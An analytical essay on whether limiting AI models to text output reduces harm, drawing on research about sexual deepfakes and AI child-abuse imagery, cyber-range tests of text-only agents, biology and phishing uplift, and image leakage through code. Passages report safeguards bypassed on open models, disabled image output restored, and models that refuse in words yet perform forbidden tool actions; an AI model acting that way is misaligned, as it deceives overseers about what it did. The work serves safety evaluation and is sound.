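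The interviews by Flynn and colleagues show that sexual fakes can do serious harm, and their study describes that harm well. But they compared their interviews with published research, not with a matched group of people whose real images had circulated, so the study can't show how the harm from fakes compares with the harm from real photographs.

The best large survey doesn't let us rank them either. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. They found that 22.6 per cent had experienced at least one form of image-based sexual abuse, defined as taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. Men and women reported it at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. Synthetic images probably made up a small part of this total.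 In an earlier survey that Umbach and colleagues cite, 1.2 per cent of respondents said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them.

Authentic images affect people differently. Umbach and colleagues describe a study of 957 victims in which 61 per cent had negative feelings about their most significant experience of abuse involving such images, while 39 per cent had neutral or positive ones. Women were more likely than men to report harm to their health, relationships, reputation or safety. Two people can suffer very different harm from material in the same modality, so an average for images is a poor guide to the worst cases.

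Estimates of how many people have been the subject of a sexual fake vary widely. In studies of adults, they range from 1.8 to 14.1 per cent, according to Flynn and colleagues. Among young people, one American survey found 6 per cent of those aged 13 to 20, and another study found 36 per cent of those aged 13 to 17. The slight difference in age can't explain the sixfold gap, which probably reflects how the researchers recruited people and worded their questions. These figures are too inconsistent for calculating how much harm a ban on image output would prevent.

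No survey appears to have put the same questions to people depicted in synthetic images, people whose real images had circulated, and people who were the subject of sexual stories or messages. Such a survey would be hard to do well because the experiences overlap. In the study of 957 victims, more than a third said that harassment had followed, and some of it was presumably in writing. A survey could still ask about the worst single incident and what form it took. Without that comparison, the belief that a fake picture hurts more than a degrading story is plausible but untested.

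Many victims never appear in any official record. In the ten-country survey, 30.9 per cent of victims had told nobody what happened, and only 38.8 per cent had reported it to anyone in authority, including online platforms. If children are as reluctant to report abuse as adults, hotline records leave out a great deal of it.

### What hotlines count

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assesses material reported by the public and found by its own analysts. The charity identified 3,443 realistic AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 AI-generated still images for 2025, about 1 per cent of the 449,298 criminal images the charity recorded that year. About 5 per cent of the criminal videos were AI-generated.

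The number of videos rose very sharply, but other measures grew far less. The table combines these counts with the two-year total of 15,036 items in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives the 2024 figures for still images and for all items by subtraction.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained it | 193 | 491 |
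| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| All images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 |

The number of videos rose more than 260-fold and the number of reports by 154 per cent, but the total number of items rose by only about a seventh, and the number of still images fell by a third. The Internet Watch Foundation says that developers released many open-source video models in 2025, and its analysts believe that some offenders moved from stills to video. If they are right, offenders changed modality as soon as better tools became available, and a count of one modality would have missed the change. Because still images fell, a restriction on them alone would have appeared to work in 2025 even if it had no effect.

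The counts also depend on where analysts look. One report can contain many items, so a single large collection can change the annual total. The fall in still images didn't last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Reports from children themselves are rising too. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes Report Remove, a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, but the reports come from the people affected, so they don't depend on where analysts search.

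British law sorts criminal images into three categories, of which Category A is the most serious. The Internet Watch Foundation placed 65 per cent of AI-generated videos in Category A in 2025, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. For still images, the figures were 23 per cent and 15 per cent. The British government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, appears to mislabel these figures, comparing AI videos with non-AI images and AI images with non-AI videos. The error seems to come from a summary page on the foundation's website.

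Even the correct figures don't prove that AI makes offenders produce more extreme material. AI-generated stills were more likely than others to be in Category A, but they were also more likely to be in Category C, the least serious (64 per cent compared with 50). The proportions also change quickly. The Japan Times (2025) reported that 78 per cent of the AI videos found in the first half of that year were in Category A, which implies about 57 per cent in the second half. Among all criminal images, AI-generated or not, Category C rose from 29 to 50 per cent in one year. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Severity of Images* explains that the mix depends partly on which websites its analysts search, what the public reports and which police data they review.

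These records contain little written material because of how they define what to count. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, removes and counts images and videos. Possessing a story about an invented child is also normally legal in England, so a hotline has little reason to record one. In 2025 the IWF found companion-chatbot sites that offered both sexual conversations with simulated child characters and tools for making illegal images. It could include the images in its statistics but not the conversations.

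Drawings are scarce in the records as well. The charity assessed only 82 AI-generated items as prohibited images, such as cartoons, compared with the 8,029 realistic ones. That may mean offenders prefer realism, or that analysts concentrate on realistic material because it may show a child who needs help.

### Routes of harm to real children

Many of the synthetic images that hotlines count involve real children. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page with links to customised models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of past abuse. The distinction in American case law between virtual and real imagery offers these victims little comfort.

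*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists seven ways such material harms or could harm children. It covers only images and video, so the second column of the table is an inference from how each kind of harm works.

| Route of harm | Could text alone do it? |
|---|---|
| Depicting real children, including past victims | No, though a story can name a child |
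| Coercion, grooming and extortion | Partly, because messages do much of the work |
| Making abuse seem normal | Possibly |
| Drawing new people into offending | Possibly |
| Adolescents' abuse of classmates | Partly, through stories about them |
| Hampering the search for victims | Seldom, because the difficulty lies in telling fakes from photographs |
| Creating a market | Yes, as Arthur's subscription site for stories shows |

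The harms that depend most on realistic images are depicting real children and hampering investigators, and the evidence for both is strong. Investigators spend time checking whether a picture shows a real child, which delays help for children who are being abused. Some platforms don't say in their reports whether an image is synthetic, often because they don't know or are afraid of labelling an image of a real child in danger as synthetic.

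Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports about the financial extortion of children, in which 11 per cent of the cases with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images. Even a perfect restriction on image generators would not have affected the other 89 per cent, though the share involving fabricated images could grow as the tools spread.

Adolescents' use of these tools has become a separate problem. In one survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. In another, 56 per cent of law enforcement professionals had encountered "nudify" tools being used on minors. These adolescents may have no sexual interest in younger children. Some act from curiosity, peer pressure or revenge, so restricting easy tools might work better with them than with committed offenders.

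### Escalation or replacement

The hardest dispute is over whether using synthetic material in private makes people more likely to seek records of real abuse or to abuse a child, a claim known as the escalation hypothesis. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A user may develop a tolerance and look for more extreme material, or someone who has always resisted an attraction to children may try synthetic images because they seem safe and then lose other inhibitions. The second possibility depends partly on whether people believe the material is legal. In a British survey, 40 per cent of adults either thought that AI-generated abuse imagery was legal or weren't sure.

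The substitution hypothesis holds that synthetic material takes the place of real abuse or of records of it. (Substitution here means a change in what a person uses or does, not a move to another provider.) Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the modern argument to the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri, who suggested in 2018 that material made without any child might give some people a harmless outlet. Both hypotheses could be true of different people, in which case the total effect would depend on how many people each one describes.

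In a 2022 study of offenders by Insoll and colleagues, people who used abuse material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. Many also feared that their use would lead them to do something worse. Such findings are consistent with escalation, but people with stronger urges may both use more material and seek more contact, even if the material has no effect on them.

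This kind of correlation can appear even when the material reduces offending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have strong urges and 1,000 have weak ones. Without the material, 20 per cent of those with strong urges and 2 per cent of those with weak urges would offend. Using the material cuts a person's risk by a quarter, but people with strong urges are four times as likely to use it.

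| Invented group | Users who offend | Non-users who offend |
|---|---|---|
| Strong urges | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Weak urges | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 123 of 1,000 (12.3%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

In this example, users offend more than twice as often as non-users overall, although the material makes every user less likely to offend. A researcher who couldn't measure the strength of people's urges would see only the overall rates in the bottom row and might conclude that the material was dangerous. The example isn't evidence that the material reduces offending, since the same bottom row could equally come from a population in which it increases offending.

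Sampling is another problem. Police and clinics see people who were caught or who sought help. Neither group is likely to include someone who used synthetic material for years and never harmed a child, or someone who abused a child without being detected. Users' fear of escalating deserves attention, but people can be wrong about what they would otherwise have done.

Evidence for substitution has the opposite weakness. Some studies of whole populations, including one by Milton Diamond and colleagues in 2011, found that sexual offences, among them child abuse, were less common when pornography was more available. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that these natural experiments are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't control who had access. Policing, reporting and social conditions may have changed at the same time. A national rate could also fall even if some people became more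 dangerous.

Generative models make the older evidence on both sides harder to apply. A user can now request endless variations on a private fantasy, which might speed up escalation or make real material less attractive. In a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, some offenders discussed sharing AI images as a deliberate "gateway" to records of real abuse. Their remarks are good evidence of what they intended, but not of whether sharing the images leads people to those records.

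Researchers cannot run randomised trials of abuse material, so better evidence would have to come from following the same people over time or from comparing places that changed their laws in different years. The judges in Anderegg's case found the existing research inconclusive, and that still seems right.

Even less is known about fictional stories and drawings. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Christensen and colleagues, who argued that users of virtual imagery may build up tolerance and come to believe that nobody is harmed. Neither mechanism requires a photograph, so both could apply to stories. But this argument is theoretical, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues say there is scant evidence that such beliefs raise the risk of offending. No study appears to have measured whether reading fictional stories about abuse, or looking at drawings of it, makes a person more or less likely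 to offend.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that anyone who claims synthetic imagery is harmless should have to prove it. They leave open whether carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated abuse imagery, might one day help some people avoid offending. That burden of proof seems fair for realistic images even if escalation never occurs, because the images can victimise real children and delay the rescue of others. A story about an invented child does neither, so the case against it depends much more on how it affects readers, which nobody has measured.

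## Tests of harms that need only text or code

It is easier to test whether a text-only model can break into a computer network than to test how a story affects its readers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose specification lists text as its only output, broke into a well-defended network in every run it completed. A ban on images, audio and video would not have changed that result. The evidence on biological weapons and fraud is less clear, but most of what a model could contribute to either is also text.

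A model can act on a computer by writing only text. It writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Developers call a model an agent when it works towards a goal in this way.

### Cyberattack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI also built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest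 cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

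AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show what the models can do but not how much of it a member of the public could get them to do. Zorz (2026) lists other reasons for caution in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. No security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. A large bank with a good security team would presumably be a harder target.

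Still, the results show how quickly a permitted output can become more dangerous. Under the same text-only rule, a model available in December could do far more damage than one available in April.

Attackers have also misused models that cannot make pictures. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic considers the greatest danger to be that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack, and such speed and scale don't depend on pictures or sound.

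Open-weight models are less capable than closed ones, but their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

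Other tests give a sense of what that gap means:

- UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on The Last Ones. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's strongest result for an openly available model.

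If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. But AISI warns that the past gap can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

### Biology

Researchers use two kinds of evidence to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In a knowledge test, they ask the model questions and count the right answers. In a randomised trial, they give the model to some novices and not to others, then compare what the two groups achieve. A model can score well on a knowledge test without being much use to a novice, who may not know what to ask, or may understand the answer but lack the manual skill to act on it.

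*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. On the main measure, completing a core sequence of tasks, 5.2 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

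This null result is weaker than it sounds. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. Exploratory analyses suggested that participants with AI started tasks more readily and got further through them, though they were no more likely to finish. The models also date from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

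AI models helped novices far more with work on a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and coding tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did the written tasks over two months, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. The contrast with the laboratory trial is still plausible, because a novice can submit a model's written answer directly but has to carry out laboratory work by hand.

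The laboratory trial also gives some support to modality restrictions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. A model that made videos on request might therefore teach laboratory work better than one that only writes. But a ban on video output wouldn't remove the demonstrations already online, or stop a model that only writes from using a photograph of a user's work to explain what went wrong.

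The evidence doesn't show that a novice could build a biological weapon with a text model's help, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on this harm either. A developer who relied on the text-only format to set that limit would need reason to believe that written help will remain insufficient as models improve, and a small trial of models from mid-2025 can't provide it.

### Fraud

Phishing is easier to test because researchers can send harmless messages and count the clicks. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. Among people who received a generic phishing email, 12 per cent clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails tailored by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote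 by itself, and 56 per cent when a person could correct the system's work.

The trial clearly shows that tailored emails did better than generic ones. But with only about 25 people in each group, it can't show that AI and human experts are equally good, since the true difference between them could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A click is also only the first step in a fraud, and some people who click will not go on to enter a password or send money.

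In 2025 Heiding worked with Reuters on a related test in which 108 older volunteers received phishing emails written by chatbots. About 11 per cent clicked. This wasn't a true replication, because the emails were generic and no group received emails written by human experts. The rate was close to the 12 per cent for generic emails in the earlier trial, which suggests that tailoring might matter more than who writes the email. Tailoring takes little work with a model, so a criminal who could once research a few dozen victims might now target many thousands.

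Unlike hacking, fraud can make use of cloned voices, so removing audio output prevents one kind of fraud but not email fraud. It also leaves political persuasion possible, because written conversation alone can shift opinions.

### Restricting the subject instead

The obvious alternative is to restrict content that helps with cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

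The other improvements in the new model raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5, or about a sixth of that gain. The cuts look more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but an attacker can often try a second target. If the two attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time would break into at least one of two targets about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without the cuts.

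The likely reason is that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair a flaw usually understands enough to exploit it, so a model can learn much of the skill from ordinary code. Moonshot kept that general ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Deeper cuts might have reduced the hacking score further, but they would probably have made the model less useful to programmers and network defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

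The availability of other models also weakens the restriction. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks. An attacker could download that model to get some of the ability that Moonshot had removed.

Content restrictions seem to work better when a company runs the model itself, because it can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against cyber misuse. But it can report only the misuse it detects, and some of these models have few users because access is limited. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the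 British and American institutes similarly reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another open model, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Restricting a model by subject is therefore difficult, especially once anyone can download it. But even Moonshot's modest cuts did more to limit hacking than a ban on image output could have.

### What modality limits can fairly claim

A defender of modality limits could reply that nobody designed them to prevent hacking or biological weapons. Smoke alarms are worth having even though they don't stop burglars, and modality limits could likewise be worth having even if they deal with only one class of harm.

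This reply holds for sexual imagery. A fake nude has to be an image, so a service that can't produce images, either directly or through code, can't supply one. Given the harm that victims describe, this restriction is worthwhile. Users may still go elsewhere, which would limit how much good the restriction does, but the existence of hacking has no bearing on that.

The reply fails when someone uses the restriction to support a claim about a system's overall risk. Removing image harm lowers the total, but the size of the reduction doesn't show how much harm remains. Hacking needs only text or code, so the rule doesn't reduce it, and judging by the cyber tests, the harm from it can grow within months.

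Restricting a model to text may help indirectly, because a company that doesn't have to review pictures could spend the money it saves on safeguards against hacking and fraud. But the company could also treat "text-only" as a reason to test less. That would be a mistake, because GPT-6 Astra was text-only when it solved Zero Energy.

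## Tests of whether models can be held to one kind of output

A text-only model can still give its users pictures. Claude, for example, has no image generator but draws charts by writing code. An agent can also operate other programs by writing commands, as GPT-6 Astra did when it attacked a network. Whether a limit on output holds therefore depends on what other software does with the text and how well the model writes for that software.

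### From text to pictures

Every digital file is a sequence of numbers, and anyone can write those numbers as letters and digits. In principle, a model that can write any text can write any file, including a photograph or a recording. It could deliver a picture in at least three ways:

1. It could write out the image file, character by character.
2. It could write a program that draws the picture.
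3. As an agent, it could get another program to make the picture.

Writing out a photograph character by character is close to impossible for a model because compression strips out an image file's regular patterns. Each character is therefore hard to predict from the ones before it, and one error can spoil the rest of the picture. Length is no longer the obstacle. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes about 133,000 characters of plain text, and in Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026), an informal test by a company that sells coding tools, Claude Opus 5.5 used about 256,000 tokens (pieces of words) on its best drawing of a laptop.

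Drawing with a program is much easier. An SVG file describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a red circle with a given size and position, and a web browser draws them. Models can apply some of what they learn from prose to this task. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic research in which one internal feature of a model responded to eyes in prose, in SVG code and in faces typed with keyboard characters.

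Nobody can specify the skin, hair and shadow in a realistic picture of a person as a manageable list of shapes. An image generator learns how they look from a huge number of pictures and stores the result in its parameters, which a text model can't write out from memory. Code can produce lifelike images of simple scenes, such as glass balls on a table, by calculating the paths of light, but to show a politician taking a bribe it would need a detailed digital model of his face and body. *VFIG* (2026), which presents models that turn figures into SVG code, cites the fact that they don't produce natural images or faces as a reason for releasing them without special safeguards. Similarly, a short program can play a tune, but cloning a voice takes a trained voice model.

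An agent that can output only text can still produce images by sending a short prompt to an image generator. It needs only access to a generator, or an internet connection and a computer to install one on. Installation used to take some technical skill, but a coding agent can now do much of it, so a text model can make it easier for users to get photographic images even if it can't generate them itself.

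### How well models draw with code

In October 2024, Willison asked 16 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG (*Pelicans on a bicycle*). He doubted they had seen such a picture in training. One model drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle. A year later, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he still found the best models' attempts laughable. By November 2026, Playcode was using the pelican as a control, and all 40 of its models passed. Its staff judged the drawings by eye, so passing may mean only that the bird was recognisable.

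Two larger benchmarks also show rapid progress. In *VectorGym*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score drawings of icons, diagrams, emojis and illustrations out of 100. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,616 descriptions and scored the results from 1 to 5, using a judge they had trained on human ratings.

| Model | Year of release | VectorGym (out of 100) | SVG-Score (1 to 5) |
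|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 74.6 | 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open-weight) | 2025 | 25.8 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | – | 3.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open-weight) | 2025 | 66.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 89.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 93.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | – | 3.99 |

GPT-4o scored about 37 per cent of the way up the five-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 75 per cent. Both benchmarks mainly reward a drawing for matching its description, so a cartoon can score highly. In VectorGym, human raters were also stricter than the AI judge. Cipriano and colleagues point out that vector graphics are more abstract than natural images, with sparser structure and distinctive colours. GPT-5.1's score of 93 therefore doesn't measure how close its drawings came to photographs.

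Small models are catching up too. *SVGauge* (2025) found that models with eight or nine billion parameters typically struggled with even basic SVG drawings. Within months, Rodriguez and colleagues had trained an open model of that size to score 72.8, almost level with GPT-4o. The training took about two days on eight graphics processors, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Specialised training can even put a model ahead of better-known ones. In a blind ranking of icons, 30 designers and engineers preferred those of the specialised model in *SVGen* (2025) to those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

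Good models still did poorly on harder drawing tasks in 2026. In April, *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) classed drawing from a written description as unsolved for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. In July, *Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) tested whether models could make precise changes to existing SVG files. Claude Sonnet 5 fully succeeded 15 per cent of the time and GPT-5 only 2.5 per cent, although 40 per cent of Claude's answers and 85 per cent of GPT-5's were cut off. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, so today's best models may do considerably better.

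Letting models see what they draw will probably improve their drawings further. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls the usual method blind drawing, because the model writes all the code without looking at the picture. It proposes showing the model its unfinished drawing as it works. Models already do much better when they have a picture to copy. *Graphic-Design-Bench* found that GPT-5.4 could reproduce a given design almost faithfully in code. Copying a photograph adds little harm in itself, because the user already has the photograph, but the user could ask the model to make changes as it copies.

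Leakage from a text-only service is therefore already high and growing for diagrams and simple cartoons, but it remains low for realistic images of people as long as the service can't access an image generator. A text-only rule does much less to prevent a degrading cartoon of a classmate than a fake photograph of her.

### Words inside pictures

Conversely, a model restricted to images can still produce text, because a picture can contain words. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators for pictures containing slurs, insults and sexually explicit words, and all five produced them. Depending on the generator, one filter designed to detect offensive scenes caught 6 to 16 per cent of these pictures, and another caught 27 to 46 per cent.

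Software that read the words in the picture and then classified them did better, catching between 50 and 91 per cent. It did best with the generator that wrote most legibly. Small spelling errors could fool it even when a person would still recognise the insult. Checking the user's request instead doesn't solve the problem, because some phrases are offensive only beside a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues also tried existing methods of removing offensive content from the models themselves, but these either failed or damaged ordinary lettering too.

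Images can be used for much more than insults. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for images that would help someone do harm, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. On average, 11 image generators refused 2.45 per cent of them. The strictest, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, refused 5.38 per cent. These figures don't measure how often people make such requests, but they suggest that developers have concentrated on nudity and gore and neglected the harm that plain-looking documents can do.

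Five raters also compared 100 of the images with text versions and judged the images more useful for harm. The gap was largest for forged evidence and fake screens, which would be expected if these work by looking official. But the raters also found images more useful for guiding harmful actions, which counts against the view that instructions work best as text. The evidence is limited, because many of the images contained written instructions and the raters judged only how useful the images looked, without anyone trying to use them. Still, adding picture output to a chatbot may make both its fakes and its instructions more dangerous.

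### Similar harmful requests in different forms

*UniSAFE* turned similar harmful aims into requests for text and for pictures. The table gives the percentage of requests that led OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to produce harmful output.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write text from a written request | 6.2 | 36.4 |
| Write text about a picture and a written request | 12.7 | 36.0 |
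| Make a picture from a written request | 26.4 | 44.0 |
| Edit a picture | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Combine several pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 |

GPT-5 and Gemini both produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text. Given only a written request, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to produce a harmful picture as harmful text. The comparison is imperfect because the picture tests used 781 harmful aims and the text tests used a separate set of 1,226. The Gemini tests also used one model for pictures and another for text. Nexus-GEN, an open model, produced harmful pictures and harmful text at almost the same rate.

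The two companies' safeguards also worked differently for pictures than for text. Most of GPT-5's refusals to write harmful text came from the model itself. With pictures, neither company's model wrote a refusal. Only the surrounding system blocked requests, so there was apparently no second check if it missed one.

These results give developers a practical reason to restrict modality. A company that can't guard pictures as well as text may do better to leave pictures out than to offer them with a weak filter. The case for leaving a feature out is strongest for photo editing, because fakes of real people usually begin there.

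Safety filters for images often seem to rely on the accompanying text. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested hosted image editors with pictures that already showed violence or hate. When the user asked for a neutral edit, such as better image quality, two of the more heavily filtered editors blocked only 24.2 and 22.4 per cent of requests. They blocked far more when the wording revealed a harmful purpose.

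*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten models that read pictures and answer in text. When the written request was harmful, five models refused more than 90 per cent of the time, whether it came with a harmful picture, a blank one or none. When the question was neutral, refusal rates across the models ranged from 10 to 93 per cent with harmful photographs and from 61 to 100 per cent with pictures of harmful text. These tests concern input, but software that depends on words will also miss many of the pictures a product is meant to block.

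### One network for text and pictures

Many chatbots create images by passing a written description to a separate image generator. A unified model generates both text and images with one network. In one common design, software divides pictures into small patches and gives each patch a code from a fixed list. The network learns to predict the next item in a sequence, which can be part of a word or the code for a patch. A separate decoder then turns the codes back into pixels.

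A company can make a unified model text-only by blocking the image codes or leaving out the decoder, but the network still has what it learned about images, including how to generate them. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unified model Tar occasionally produced image codes during text-only tasks. These codes are useless to a reader without a decoder, but they show that the network itself doesn't reliably keep to text.

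Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it turned off. OpenAI showed GPT-4o making images in May 2024 but didn't offer image generation to ChatGPT users until March 2025. For those ten months, customers had a text model in practice, although the network could do more. The restriction held until OpenAI lifted it. When Meta released the open-weight model Chameleon in 2024, it disabled image output, but within weeks outside researchers had published a version that made images again.

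A unified model's written answers don't show what it can draw. In *Modal Aphasia*, researchers had ChatGPT reproduce nine film posters from memory and, separately, describe them in words. The pictures failed about 6 per cent of the requirements for an accurate copy, while the descriptions failed 45 per cent. A company that tested only the model's writing would underestimate its ability to make pictures.

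Extending a language model to handle images may also weaken its safeguards on text. Peng and colleagues compared unified models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model their developers started from. When asked for harmful text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent for Show-o2, 66.0 per cent for Tar-7B and 51.4 per cent for Bagel. The wide range suggests that much of the loss comes from how developers trained these models, and better safety training might prevent it.

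The open unified models in this test never explicitly refused to make a harmful picture, though they refused some requests for harmful text. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the image-generation process, which makes refusal difficult. Some of the pictures were harmless anyway, perhaps because the models weren't good enough to draw what the user wanted. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. Among the 11 image generators that Zhu and colleagues tested, those that followed instructions more closely also produced more harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.96, as one would expect if better models draw more accurately and hardly ever refuse.

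### Hosted and open-weight systems

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control which programs the model can use. If the company provides no image generator and no internet access, the model can't obtain a realistic picture of a person, however well it writes commands. But a user can still copy code the model writes into a browser and see a drawing.

The company has to enforce a limit on output in software, because telling the model not to use a tool is much less reliable. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models that could use tools and found cases where a model refused a harmful request in writing but still carried out the forbidden action. In one condition, this happened in 7.2 per cent of Claude's written refusals and in 34 to 53 per cent of most other models' refusals. Stronger safety instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The tests didn't involve image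 generation, but they show why a model's written refusal to draw doesn't guarantee that it hasn't called an image generator.

Filters on hosted systems are improving. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety detectors on 500 harmful images, and the best caught 44 per cent. Their own method, which checks separately what an image contains and how it could help someone do harm, caught 90.8 per cent when it used GPT-5.4. It wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless images. However, they designed the method around the same categories of harm they used to write the requests, so it may do worse on other kinds of harm.

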